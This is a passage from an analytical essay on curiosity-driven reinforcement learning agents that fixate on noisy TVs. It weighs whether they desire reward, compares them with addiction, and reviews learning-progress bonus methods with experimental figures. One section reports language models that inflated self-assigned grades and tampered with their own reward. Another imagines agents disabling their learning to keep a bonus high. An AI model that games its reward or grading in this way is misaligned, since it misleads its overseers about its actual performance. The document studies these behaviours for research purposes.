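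Turner accepts that an agent that happened to press its reward button while exploring would become more likely to press it again, and advises designers to keep the button away from it until it can foresee this effect. The maze agent presumably came to press its remote control in the same way, without needing to want the bonus.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes makes a similar argument about agents that plan. Such an agent picks the plan whose predicted results it finds most desirable, while a separate learning process edits its desires to match the reward it receives. When unexpected reward arrives, this process makes whatever the agent was thinking about more desirable. For a child eating candy, that is probably the candy. The child may later learn that candy sets off certain signals in the brain, but by then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so no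 unexpected reward is left to make the signals themselves desirable. Byrnes concludes that a planning agent is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward signal, though it may also acquire a weak desire for reward.

This argument may be weaker for a curious agent. Candy keeps its taste, but the curiosity bonus for each room fades as the world model learns. A planning agent that came to desire one room would soon find it unrewarding, and its desires would have to change again. Across many rooms, the only reliable signs of reward would be its prediction errors and the bonus itself. An agent that could represent either might come to want it. A noisy TV would interrupt this process because its bonus doesn't fade, so the agent could settle on wanting that particular TV.

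Turner's argument also plainly doesn't apply to some agents. Turner agrees that the idealised agent AIXI is a reward maximiser, but doubts that real systems will resemble it. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about the essay, cites the writer Gwern's reply that reward is the target of a broad range of learning algorithms. Whether the argument applies depends largely on how an agent plans. Byrnes assumes that the agent can't use its reward function to evaluate imagined futures and has to learn from experience what is rewarding. But a curious agent's program contains the bonus formula, so its designers could let it compute the bonus for each imagined future and choose the plan with the highest total. It would be natural to say that this agent pursues its bonus.

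A defender of the bonus view could instead attribute the desire to the whole learning process. *Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a target state, which an agent acts to bring about, from a success metric, which measures how well it is doing. The two can differ once training stops, because the agent keeps acting but is no longer adjusted. A curious agent never stops learning, so its bonus remains its success metric even if its policy aims only at a screen. But a success metric need not be something the agent wants. Even Arpaly and Schroeder, who define desire in terms of reward, hold that Juan the dancer wants his partner's approval, not the learning signal that the approval triggers.

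### Evidence from agents that can tamper

An experiment in *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) shows why tampering is weak evidence of a desire for reward. Metoyer trained agents to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents also had three artificial needs, each starting at 0.5, and earned reward for reducing the sum of the squared needs, which started at 0.75. Some agents had an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

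The first press gives the agent a reward of 0.75. The needs then grow back, which lowers its total reward, and later presses only recover what it has lost. The rewards for the needs add up to the starting sum of the needs minus the final sum, so they can't exceed 0.75 however often the agent presses. The agent can get up to 1 more by reaching the goal. An agent that wanted as much reward as possible would press once or twice and also reach the goal.

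The trained agents did much worse. Those with the reset action learned to solve the door task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 for those without it. The agents with the reset action kept their needs low, but their total discounted reward was about 0.7, less than half of the 1.46 or more available from the best routes. Their choices stayed close to random, and in two of the four settings they used the reset action less often than an agent choosing among its seven actions at random. When Metoyer added a penalty of 0.1 for each use in one of these settings, the agents solved the task in all 20 runs.

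Metoyer distinguishes the reset action from "farming", such as repeatedly dropping a key and picking it up because each pick-up satisfies a need. Pressing the TV's remote is closer to farming, because the agent gets its bonus through events in the world. But Metoyer also compares the TV to the reset action, since both give the agent control over a reward that doesn't help with the task. The TV is the more powerful trap because its bonus has no upper limit.

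Evidence from language models is also hard to interpret. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, models that graded their own work inflated the grades when the grades set their reward. Metoyer cites Denison and colleagues' finding that language models trained on tasks they could game sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Both results show that training can produce tampering, but training on self-assigned grades will strengthen generous grading whether or not the model cares about reward, just as training strengthens button-pressing in the maze. A better test would give an agent a choice between the reward and what the reward was meant to track, before training had strengthened either option.

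### Would the agent keep itself ignorant?

A curiosity bonus makes such a test possible because it depends on the agent's ignorance. In the earlier example, staying in the learnable room was worth about 14 and staying at the 200-pixel screen about 707, because only the room's bonus shrank with learning. If the agent had a switch that stopped its world model from learning, and used it before its first visit, the room would give a bonus of 7.07 on every visit and be worth as much as the screen. An agent that wanted the bonus and could foresee this would use the switch.

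The test works only if the agent understands how learning will change its bonus. Lidayan and colleagues write that an ideal learner must "plan through its own learning", and give the example of a caterpillar on a weed deciding whether to crawl to a nearby bush. The caterpillar should consider that it will learn whether the bush has food, and can return to the weed if there is none. A curious agent would similarly have to predict how its observations will change its later predictions. It must also choose before it has ever used the switch. Otherwise, it might keep flipping the switch only because it once did so by accident and the bonus stayed high.

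Suppose the agent had a switch that kept the bonus high by stopping its predictor from learning. If the agent understood this and still left the switch alone, that would be strong evidence that it didn't want the bonus above all. An agent that wants knowledge would refuse to use the switch, because it would stop the agent from learning. But an agent that wants failed predictions would use it, just as one that wants the bonus would, since a predictor that can't learn keeps failing. To tell these two agents apart, we would need to offer another choice, in which the agent could set the bonus high while its predictions succeeded.

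| What the agent wants | Keeps its predictor ignorant? | Sets a high bonus without a failed prediction? |
|---|---|---|
| The bonus signal | Yes | Yes |
| Failed predictions | Yes | No |
| Knowledge | No | No |

An agent might also keep its predictor ignorant to protect its present aims. Everitt and colleagues describe agents that judge the future by their current reward function, even if that function will later change. A curious agent's current function includes its current world model, so the room would seem to be worth 7.07 on every future visit. If the agent ignored the fact that learning would change its aims, it would see no benefit in the switch. If it took this into account, it would foresee losing interest in the room and might stop learning to prevent that. This applies their analysis only loosely, because they assume that the reward function carries no information about how the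 world works, and a world model does. The choice to set the bonus directly would help here too, because this agent would judge the result by its current formula and find no failed predictions to value.

The maze agent can't take this test because its world model predicts the next image, not its own learning. The agents in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents* (Haber, Mrowca and colleagues, 2018) come closer because they have a self-model that tracks the errors of their world model. To take the test, they would also need to predict how those errors would change if the world model kept learning and if it stopped.

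## Compulsion or rational pursuit of a misspecified desire

An agent that wants failed predictions, or the bonus they bring, gets what it wants by watching a noisy TV. It fails by the standards of its designer, who wanted it to explore. But we usually call a fixation a compulsion only if the agent also fails by its own standards. If it doesn't, it may be rationally pursuing a misspecified desire. Unlike a wireheading agent, it doesn't need to tamper with its reward to do this.

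### Addicts who don't want to want the drug

Addiction is the standard example of compulsion. In *The Picoeconomics of Addiction*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie (2018) describes addiction's core paradox: addicts persistently choose what they believe they don't want.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described an unwilling addict in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). This addict desires a drug but wants a different desire to guide what he does. Sider's *Frankfurt's Compatibilism* defines a person's will as the desire that succeeds in producing action, and a second-order volition as a wish that a particular desire be one's will. The unwilling addict lacks free will because the desire that moves him is not the one he wants to be moved by. A wanton addict, by contrast, doesn't care which of his desires wins. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes *Frankfurt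 II*, a wanton can still have conflicting desires, and Frankfurt counts animals and children as wantons.

The maze agent can be at most a wanton. Its program scores predictions and estimates future bonuses, but nothing in the program assesses the agent's desire for bonuses or favours another desire, so the agent can't be an unwilling addict.

However, Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, and Sripada (2017) notes in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts* that the willing and unwilling addicts both lack control over their actions. A test for compulsion therefore can't rely only on inner conflict.

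In *Addiction, Compulsion, and Weakness of the Will*, Henden discusses a test of control based on whether a person would refrain, across many similar situations, if given good reasons to. Many addicts would. In one treatment, patients typically give three urine samples a week and earn a voucher for each clean one. The vouchers grow in value with each consecutive clean sample and drop back to the starting value after a positive or missed one. These patients are significantly more likely to stay abstinent than those who receive ordinary counselling.

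The maze agent passes a crude version of this test. With a penalty of 8 for each press of the button, the agent would lose 0.93 per press on average, and further training would turn it away from the TV. Henden's own view is that addicts differ from merely weak-willed people in that effort sufficient for most people isn't enough for them. The maze agent makes no effort to leave the TV.

### Wanting without liking

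The neuroscientists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge have argued since 1993 that addiction separates wanting from liking. On their theory, repeated drug use can make the brain's dopamine systems lastingly more sensitive in vulnerable people. Cues associated with the drug then trigger stronger urges to take it, even if the drug gives no more pleasure than before. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the relevant brain regions. The rats never ate voluntarily, but they still showed normal facial signs of pleasure when researchers put a sweet solution in their mouths. The paper also describes cocaine users who could press one button for a very low dose or another for salt water. The users said both buttons were worthless, yet they pressed the cocaine button more often.

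*Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (Holton and Berridge, 2014) draws on an experiment by Cindy Wyvell, who taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, to associate a sound with sugar. She then raised dopamine in some of the rats by putting amphetamine directly into their brains. These rats showed no more pleasure in sugar than the others, and in silence they pressed the lever no more often. When the sound came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than untreated rats hearing the same sound. The effect stopped when the sound did, so it is hard to explain by a change in how good the rats expected the sugar to be.

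Desires of this kind can persist after someone learns that the thing they want is no good. Noggle (2016), in *Addiction, Compulsion, and Persistent Temptation*, repeats Holton's example of someone who wants a clever device for peeling garlic and stops wanting it on learning that it doesn't work. An addict, by contrast, can go on wanting a drug after learning that it brings no pleasure. Holton and Berridge conclude that drug addicts can be irrational both because they often act against their own view of what is best and because the drug has given them a desire that doesn't depend on any pleasure or other benefit.

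We have no reason to think that the maze agent likes anything, but we can compare the value it puts on the TV with the bonus it gets there. While the TV shows static, the agent keeps getting the bonus that made the TV attractive. If the screen turns grey, the bonus drops to zero, but the value stays high for hundreds of visits. Holton and Berridge describe something similar in gambling and other behavioural addictions, where no drug interferes with the dopamine system. A well-established desire for the activity fades very slowly, even if the gambler stops liking it. The agent therefore resembles an addict more when the screen is grey than when it shows static.

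### A learning signal that no prediction can cancel

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry* (2004), proposed a formula for how drugs could distort an agent's values. It starts from the hypothesis that brief bursts of dopamine carry the learning signal of reinforcement learning. Leaving out Redish's allowance for delays, this is the signal used in Q-learning, with the values of the current and next states, V(s) and V(s′), in place of the values of actions:

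δ = R + γV(s′) − V(s)

Once the values predict the reward correctly, δ is zero and learning stops. But cocaine raises dopamine directly, whether or not the animal expected the drug. Redish represented this as an extra surge, D, and changed the signal for states in which the animal receives a drug to

δ = max{R + γV(s′) − V(s) + D, D}

This formula uses the larger of the two quantities in the brackets, so δ can never fall below D. Every dose raises the value, however high it already is.

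The 200-pixel screen of coin tosses shows why this minimum matters. Its bonus is 7.07 per visit. If the agent stays there and the discount factor is 0.99, the next state is the same as the current one, so

δ = 7.07 + 0.99V − V = 7.07 − 0.01V

This is zero when V = 707. If the reward for each visit were 1 higher, the value would rise to 807 and stop there. If each visit instead came with a drug surge of D = 1, the value would never stop rising. In the table, the value starts at 707 and changes by a tenth of δ on each visit.

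| What the agent gets per visit | δ at the start | Value after 1,000 visits | Value after 10,000 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 7.07 | 0 | 707 | 707 |
| Bonus of 8.07 | 1 | 770 | 807 |
| Bonus of 7.07 and a drug surge of 1 | 1 | 807 | 1,707 |

In the last row the rewards are still worth only 707, so after 10,000 visits the agent overvalues the screen by 1,000. Redish argues that a drug user with such values eventually chooses the drug over larger rewards, and calls addiction "inherently irrational" for this reason. In the economists' theory of rational addiction, addicts instead get as much value as they can, but give too little weight to the distant benefits of quitting.

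Redish doubts that values in the brain grow without limit. In a variant of the model where dopamine became 1% less effective with each dose, the values stayed finite and the simulated behaviour was similar. Holton and Berridge object that dopamine creates desires directly, without making addicts expect any reward. *Rethinking computational models of addiction* raises the broader worry that our models may fit people's experience of addiction badly. Even if Redish's model is wrong about people, it describes a clear way for an agent's values to go wrong, but a noisy TV doesn't cause that error. When the TV's bonus varies, δ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, but it averages zero once the value has settled, so the agent is right about how much bonus it will get on average.

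A defender of the comparison with addiction could point to the world model instead. Its errors were supposed to shrink with learning, but no prediction can cancel the error from static, just as none can cancel D, the drug surge. However, the error from static produces a steady bonus that the agent's values can learn to predict, whereas a drug surge pushes those values above anything the agent receives.

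### Addiction on the reward theory

Addiction is a problem for Arpaly and Schroeder's theory, which defines desire by the reward system. If drugs boost the signal that creates desires, addicts should want drugs enormously and deserve full blame for what they do to get them. A review of their book *In Praise of Desire* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* repeats their example of a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car overnight. We would probably think a little less badly of a parent who did this for cocaine than of one who did it for a football match.

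Arpaly and Schroeder reply that an addict's desire is weaker than it looks. They argue that habit drives some of the behaviour, and that drugs create such high expectations of reward that disappointment produces cravings out of proportion to the desire. According to Noggle, Schroeder goes further. Repeating a rewarding action normally strengthens the motivation for it less and less, but drugs bypass this limit. Schroeder concludes that addicts are "moved by forces other than desires" to the extent that their addictions move them. The reviewer is unconvinced and suggests that cravings show how strong the desire is.

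This dispute matters less for the maze agent, because nothing about the TV bypasses the limit. The learning signal shrinks as the value approaches 707, as it would for any steady reward. If the reward theory applies to the agent at all, the agent's motivation to watch the TV is proportional to its desire, and it resembles the football fan more than the cocaine user.

### The case for rational pursuit

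Suppose an agent wants only to get as much curiosity bonus as possible. Watching the TV best satisfies that desire, and better information wouldn't change its choice. Burda and colleagues point out that even with a perfect model of a random environment, the agent would seek the transitions with the highest entropy, so learning more about its surroundings would only make it better at finding noise.

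The agent isn't being short-sighted either, because the screen's advantage over the learnable room grows as the agent gives more weight to the future. With a discount factor of 0.5, staying at the screen is worth 14.1 and staying in the room is worth 9.4. With the earlier factor of 0.99, the figures are 707 and 14.

One limit of this argument is that the maze agent doesn't plan. Rational action usually involves believing that an action will bring about something one wants, and a habit can operate without such a belief. Much depends on what a learned value is. Holton and Berridge show how an animal could keep a running average of how good a food has been, without remembering every sample:

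new average = old average + (latest sample − old average) / number of samples

If two strawberries averaged 7 and the third is a 10, the new average is 7 + (10 − 7)/3 = 8. Most reinforcement learning relies on a rule of this kind. Holton and Berridge observe that the rule could produce a belief about how good strawberries are or directly set how strongly the animal wants them.

The maze agent's value of 707 is ambiguous in the same way. If it is a kind of belief about future bonuses, the belief is true, and the agent acts reasonably on it. If it is only the strength of a desire, it can't be true or false, though it can be proportionate to what the agent gets. Calling the agent "rational" then means little more than that it is well adapted to its reward. The word is a much better fit for an agent that searches through possible futures and chooses the TV because of the bonus it predicts there.

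The agent may also misjudge the alternatives. The bonus for a place changes as the world model learns, so old values can be out of date. If someone rearranged the furniture in a room that the agent had found boring, the room could be worth visiting again, but the agent would stay away because its old estimate was low. This matters little when the choice is between 707 and 14, because the estimate for the room would have to be about 50 times too low to change the decision, but it matters much more if the building also contains something valuable that the agent has never found.

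### When the agent also has a task

In the maze experiment, the agent was also trained to reach a goal. Programs usually combine the two rewards before training:

total reward = task reward + w × curiosity bonus

The weight w sets how much the bonus counts. In tests on five Atari games, Burda and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 without tuning it.

To see what this does, suppose the agent is standing at the screen and the goal is 100 steps away. Reaching the goal earns 20 and puts the agent back where it started, so it can earn 20 every 100 steps. It knows the route well enough to get no bonus along the way. At a discount factor of 0.99, going to the goal again and again is worth

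20 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 11.5

| Discount factor | Weight of the bonus | Worth of the TV | Worth of the goal | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 7.07 | 11.5 | Goal |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 14.1 | 11.5 | TV |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.0005 | TV |

Doubling the weight on the curiosity bonus is enough to keep the agent at the TV. The designer has only changed how much the bonus counts, so it would be odd to say that this weakened the agent's will.

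The agent's behavior in the last row is more like a human failing, because it stays at the TV although the goal gives nearly three times as much reward per step. If the discount factor expresses how much the agent cares about the future, the agent makes no mistake. If the designer chose the factor only to make training easier, we could say that it keeps the agent from getting what it wants, but we would need evidence that the agent wants reward over a longer period than it was trained to optimize for.

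Whether the agent has conflicting desires depends on how we count them. On the reward theory, it might have one desire for the goal and another for failed predictions, since both contribute to the learning signal. It would then resemble a wanton with conflicting desires, and whichever reward had the larger total would determine what it does. But the policy never receives the two rewards separately, so the agent could equally have a single desire for a mixture of them.

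Weakness of will requires more than two rewards. Henden describes two accounts of it. On the first, a weak-willed person gives up a resolution too easily when faced with the kind of temptation it was meant to overcome. On the second, the person acts against a judgement about what is best while still holding that judgement. The maze agent makes no resolutions, and if its values rank the TV first and it goes to the TV, it isn't acting against anything like a judgement.

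Ignorance is probably a better explanation of the delay in the maze. The agent never found the goal without a bonus, so an agent that meets the TV first may have no estimate of what the goal is worth, and would not be choosing the TV over a goal it knows about.

### "Procrastination" in front of the TV

In the Google blog post *Curiosity and Procrastination in Reinforcement Learning*, Savinov and Lillicrap (2018) described the behaviour as "procrastination-like" because the agent flips channels forever when it should be looking for a valuable item elsewhere in the maze.

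Savinov and Lillicrap saw something similar in their tests. The agent carried a laser-like gadget that could mark walls but didn't help find the item. An agent with a prediction-error bonus kept marking walls. Savinov and Lillicrap write that the marks were predictable in theory, but that predicting them apparently took more knowledge of physics than the agent had. As with the digits of π, a better world model could therefore have ended the fixation.

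To someone waiting for the agent to finish its task, it looks like it is procrastinating. But people who procrastinate usually intend to do the task later, and an agent that has never found the item has no such intention.

Even an agent that knows about the goal wouldn't procrastinate under ordinary discounting. In the example with a weight of 0.01, watching for one more step adds 0.07 but reduces the goal's worth by 1%, or about 0.12, so the agent should leave at once. With a weight of 0.02, one more step adds 0.14, so the agent should stay, and the same is true at every later step. If the values are correct and the bonus is steady, the best plan is either to leave now or never to leave.

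Real procrastination can come from hyperbolic discounting, which makes preferences reverse as a temptation gets close. Suppose an agent divides each reward by 1 plus the number of steps until it arrives, and must choose between a reward of 5 and a reward of 10 that arrives four steps later. When the smaller reward is ten steps away, the two are worth 0.45 and 0.67, so the agent plans to wait for the larger one. When the smaller reward is available immediately, they are worth 5 and 2, so the agent takes the smaller one. With an ordinary discount factor of 0.99, the larger reward is always worth 1.92 times the smaller one, so the preference never reverses.

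Redish's model produces hyperbolic discounting by adding several ordinary discount rates, so designers could build a curious agent that repeatedly plans to leave the TV and then changes its mind. "Procrastinating" would describe this agent better than the one in the maze.

### What would show a compulsion

To show that the TV overrides a competing desire, we would need to find that desire in the agent. Many agents estimate values separately from the policy that chooses their actions. If the value estimates were consistently higher for the goal than for the TV, but the agent kept choosing the TV, it would resemble someone acting against their own judgement. Pressing the button occasionally wouldn't count, because the policy picks actions partly at random.

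If the agent failed to respond to relevant information, that would also suggest compulsion. In Noggle's example, you want a Guinness and set off for the corner shop. When you hear that the shop doesn't sell it, you lose the motivation to go there but still want the Guinness. A maze agent would keep visiting a screen that had turned grey, but it would be just as slow to abandon a goal that had stopped giving reward. This slowness is a general weakness of learning without planning. The case for compulsion would be stronger if the agent quickly gave up on other places that had stopped giving reward but kept returning to the screen.

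The third kind of evidence would be a value estimate that stayed higher than the rewards the agent received. Experimenters could record the bonuses after each visit, add them up using the agent's discount factor, and compare the total with the estimate. A gap just after the screen turned grey would show only that learning takes time, but one that persisted or grew while the TV kept producing the same bonus would resemble the gap in Redish's drug user.

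| Diagnosis | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Overridden desire | The agent's own values favour the goal, but it keeps going to the TV |
| Insensitivity to information | It quickly gives up other places that stop paying, but not the TV |
| Inflated value | The TV's value stays above the bonuses the agent receives |
| Rational pursuit of a misspecified desire | The values are accurate, and the agent leaves when it learns of something that pays more |

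Redish's model also suggests a test that doesn't require measuring values directly. Once an animal has learned that a light predicts food, it learns little about a tone later played with the light, because it already expects the food. Psychologists call this blocking. Redish predicted that cocaine would not show blocking, because its dopamine surge would keep producing a learning signal even when the animal expected the drug.

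Experimenters could try the same thing with an agent that adds up the values of separate cues. They would wait until the TV's value had settled, then put a lamp next to the TV. If the values were accurate, the learning signal would average zero and the lamp would gain no lasting value. If the agent later went to the lamp in a room without a TV, that would be evidence that something like a drug surge was still driving its values up.

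## How bonuses for learning progress work and how well they resist noise

A penalty for pressing the button can drive an agent away from a noisy TV, but the designer has to know about the TV first. A more general remedy is a curiosity bonus that rewards the agent when its world model improves instead of when its predictions fail. Schmidhuber proposed this in his 1991 paper *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, which also described the flaw in his first scheme.

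### Reward for a falling error

In that paper, Schmidhuber defined curiosity as the desire to improve a predictor of the environment's reactions. Alongside the world model, his agent has a confidence module, which learns how large the world model's error usually is in each situation. After every step, the program trains the confidence module on the latest error and checks how much its estimate for that situation has changed:

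reward = estimated error before training − estimated error after training

A fall in the estimate earns a positive reward, and a rise earns a negative one.

Rewarding learning progress can limit how much an agent earns from noise. Suppose the confidence module, which predicts the world model's error, is a table with a separate entry for each situation. Each visit's reward is the old entry minus the new one, so the rewards from many visits add up to the first entry minus the last. If the entry for a coin toss starts at 1 and the world model's error is always 0.5, the agent can earn only 0.5 in total, however often it tosses the coin. This limit isn't guaranteed if the module is a neural network, because training it on one situation also changes its estimates for others.

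Schmidhuber tested the idea in a world of 100 states, where some reactions to the agent's actions were random and others were predictable. The curious agent soon concentrated on the states where its model could still improve, so its error on the predictable reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. He also expected such an agent to learn easy things before hard ones. In a later summary, he wrote that babies and scientists, too, lose interest in things "predicted to remain unpredictable despite some effort".

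### The leaf and the white wall

A program can also measure progress without a confidence module, by checking whether the agent's average error has fallen over the last few moments. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007), in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, pointed out that this works only while the agent keeps doing the same kind of thing. Researchers had tested it on a robot that could only move its head and predict where bright points would appear. If a robot with several activities stops predicting how another creature will react and starts gripping an object, its average error may fall simply because gripping is easier to predict.

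Suppose a robot is rewarded by how much its prediction error falls. It watches a leaf flutter in the wind, with an average error of 5, then turns to a blank white wall, where its error is 0. It gets a reward of 5, although it has learned nothing about leaves or walls. Turning back gives it a reward of -5, so the rewards cancel over a full cycle. But if the designer rounds negative rewards up to zero, the robot can get 5 every time it turns to the wall. Oudeyer and colleagues warn that even without rounding, the reward for switching activities can exceed the reward for getting better at one of them, which makes the robot's behaviour unstable.

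To fix this, they have the program compare the robot's current error with its errors in similar situations, even if those happened long ago. When the robot looks at the leaf, the program compares its error with those for earlier leaves and finds no improvement. It finds none at the wall either, so the robot gets no bonus for turning from one to the other. Oudeyer and colleagues put a robot with this kind of bonus on a baby's play mat with objects it could learn to manipulate. The robot began with situations that were easy to learn, moved on to harder ones, and avoided those where it could learn nothing.

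### False progress on a fair coin

Comparing like with like isn't enough if the program measures progress on the same observation it used for training. Suppose a world model predicts the tosses of a fair coin, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Its prediction starts at 0.5, the best possible value, and moves a tenth of the way towards the result after each toss. If the first toss lands heads, the prediction moves to 0.55.

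| | Squared error before training | Squared error after training | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the toss just seen | 0.25 | 0.2025 | 0.0475 |
| On average for a new toss | 0.25 | 0.2525 | −0.0025 |

The model has become slightly worse at predicting the coin, but on the toss it has just seen, it appears to have improved.

This happens on every toss. Moving the guess a tenth of the way towards the result leaves 0.9 of the distance, so the squared error on that toss shrinks to 0.81 of what it was. The apparent progress is therefore always 19% of the error. No guess can have an average squared error below 0.25 on a fair coin, so the average reward can't fall below 0.0475. In the long run, the guess fluctuates around 0.5 and the average reward settles at 0.05 per toss.

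A pixel that is always white gives a much smaller total. If the model starts at 0.5, its squared error falls from 0.25 towards zero, so its progress on the pixel adds up to 0.25. The coin gives the agent more reward than that, on average, by the sixth toss. An agent with this bonus could get stuck on noise, as an agent rewarded for raw error does, although its reward is nominally for learning.

The false progress would fade if the model took smaller and smaller steps, as it would if it averaged all the tosses it had seen. But designers usually keep a curious agent's world model learning at a steady rate so that it can adapt to new places. Another solution is to measure both the old and new errors on observations the model hasn't trained on yet.

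### Learning Progress Monitoring

Hou and colleagues take this approach in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring, which uses two networks. The world model predicts the next observation from the current one and the agent's action. The error model predicts how large the world model's error will be.

When a new observation arrives, the program first calculates the world model's mean squared error on it and takes the logarithm. It puts the result in a short queue, which held about 100 entries in most of the experiments. At regular intervals, it trains the world model on the stored observations and the error model on the queue. The errors in the queue come from the world model as it was before this round of training, so the error model learns what the old version's error would have been. The bonus compares the two versions:

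bonus = predicted log error of the old world model − actual log error of the current one

On the 200-pixel screen of coin tosses, a world model that has settled on 0.5 has a mean squared error of 0.25 per pixel, the natural logarithm of which is −1.39. The error model learns to predict −1.39, so the bonus is zero. In the learnable room, where the distance between prediction and observation halves each time, the mean squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.0625. If the update happens between two visits, the bonus is −1.39 − (−2.77), or about 1.39.

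Because the bonus uses logarithms, every further halving of the error also earns 1.39, however small the error has become. Improving an almost perfect prediction can therefore earn as much as learning the broad layout of a new room. In practice, a network's error eventually stops falling, and the bonus then disappears.

Hou and colleagues also prove that if the noise follows a bell curve of fixed width, and some further conditions hold, the bonus is at least a fixed fraction of the information gain and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. They call the bonus a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but they don't prove that a larger information gain always brings a larger bonus.

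### How well it worked

Hou and colleagues first repeated the test with predictable and random pairs of handwritten digits. Their bonus fell to zero for both kinds of pair after about 150 training steps. The method of Mavor-Parker and colleagues, which subtracts the predicted variance from the error, took about 400 steps and gave the two kinds different bonuses until then. A novelty bonus stayed higher for the random pairs throughout.

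Hou and colleagues also tested Learning Progress Monitoring in their three-room maze, with a flickering wall, with random photographs, and without noise. The agent could reach 2,176 different states and had no reward except its bonus. It visited an average of 1,434 states with the flickering wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than with any other method. Hou and colleagues write that the method also came first without noise, but their figures don't support this. Its average over all three versions was 1,347.6, which implies about 1,269 states in the noise-free maze. A method that rewards the agent for getting many steps away from anywhere it has recently been reached 1,276 there.

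The results for the car in a valley show a similar trade-off. Each figure is the share of possible positions and speeds that the agent covered, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With a noisy action | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Distance in steps from earlier states | 82.2% | 53.5% | 34.9% |
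| Another distance-based bonus (EME) | 89.2% | 32.5% | 63.6% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Error minus predicted variance | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Error in action-based features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

(Random network distillation trains one network to copy the outputs of another that never changes, and rewards the copying error, which falls as the agent's observations become familiar.)

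Learning Progress Monitoring's performance dropped the least when noise was added, but four other methods did better without noise. Its lead over disagreement in the noisy version is also uncertain, because its results there had a standard deviation of 14.6 percentage points across runs.

In Atari games, where the agent also received the game's own reward, the method scored best in four of six comparisons. Adding random photographs lowered its score in Space Invaders by 3.9%, while EME, a distance-based method that scored best there without noise, lost its entire score. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for random network distillation. Its bonus shrank as the agent ran out of things to learn, then jumped when the agent entered an unfamiliar area. This suggests that the method does more than avoid noise, which an agent could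 also do by losing interest in everything.

### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang begin with a more ambitious reward. Each time the world model trains, it may get better or worse at predicting things the agent saw long ago, so the ideal reward at each step would be the total improvement in its predictions of everything the agent has seen so far. Calculating this directly would mean testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step.

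There is a shortcut if future rewards count as much as immediate ones. Write e₁ for the error on some observation when the agent makes it, and e₂, e₃ and so on for the error on the same observation after each later round of training. The improvements add up to

(e₁ − e₂) + (e₂ − e₃) + … + (eₙ₋₁ − eₙ) = e₁ − eₙ

The intermediate errors cancel, so each observation contributes its error at the time minus its error at the end of training. If the program can estimate the final error in advance, it can give the agent that difference as soon as the agent makes the observation.

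A second network, the critic, provides the estimate. At each step, the program records the world model's error, trains the world model on the new observation, and measures the error on that observation again. It trains the critic to predict this second error from the agent's location and action. The bonus is then

bonus = error before training − critic's estimate of the error that will remain

With a perfect critic, the bonus for the 200-pixel screen is 7.07 − 7.07 = 0, and the bonus for the learnable room is the same as under the plain error bonus. The agent is rewarded for what it still has to learn, whereas Schmidhuber's agent is rewarded for what it has just learned. Bhaskara and Wang show that older bonuses amount to different guesses about the final error. The guess is zero for a plain prediction-error bonus, and the error after one more round of training for one-step progress.

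If the critic's estimate for a noisy place is too low, the bonus there stays high and the agent keeps coming back. Each visit gives the critic another training example, so its estimate should rise until the bonus disappears.

### The grid experiment in full

Bhaskara and Wang tested the method on their half-learnable, half-random grid. The world model received the agent's row and column and predicted the 200 pixels at that cell. A simple policy kept a running average of the bonuses at each cell and moved the agent to the neighbouring cell with the highest average, except that 30% of moves were random.

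They compared the critic with several other bonuses, including one that falls as the agent visits a cell more often. They ran random network distillation twice, once on the agent's position and once on the pixels. They also tried a critic with a separate table entry for each cell, and a reference version that used the true amount of noise. The table gives the average error on the learnable cells after 35,000 steps, over five runs, and the share of time the agent spent in the learnable half near the end.

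| Method | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| True noise level (reference) | 1.736 | 95.3% |
| Curiosity-Critic, neural network | 1.858 | 70.9% |
| Curiosity-Critic, table | 1.912 | 32.0% |
| Random network distillation, position | 2.220 | 52.8% |
| Random movement | 2.348 | 42.6% |
| One-step progress | 2.939 | 32.2% |
| Visit counts | 5.588 | 58.7% |
| Random network distillation, pixels | 6.842 | 1.3% |
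| Prediction error | 7.114 | About 0% |

The neural critic was also the fastest. Its world model's error fell below 3 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for random network distillation on the agent's position and 34,400 for one-step progress. By step 400, its estimate for the noisy cells was already within 5% of 7.07. The critic learned this quickly because it only has to predict how hard a cell is to predict, which is easier than predicting 200 pixels.

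One-step progress performed worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to the measurement, because the error on a single observation is an unreliable guide to the error that will remain. The fair coin example suggests another cause. One-step progress compares errors before and after training on the same observation, so it can reward noise even on average.

Their own critic still partly has this problem, because it learns from errors on observations that the world model has just trained on. For the fair coin, those errors average 0.213 in the long run, while the error on a new toss averages 0.263. The critic's estimate would be too low by 0.05, and the agent would keep earning that much per toss. Averaging makes the estimate steadier but doesn't remove the bias. The bias was evidently small on the grid, where the critic's estimates for noisy cells stayed close to the true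 value.

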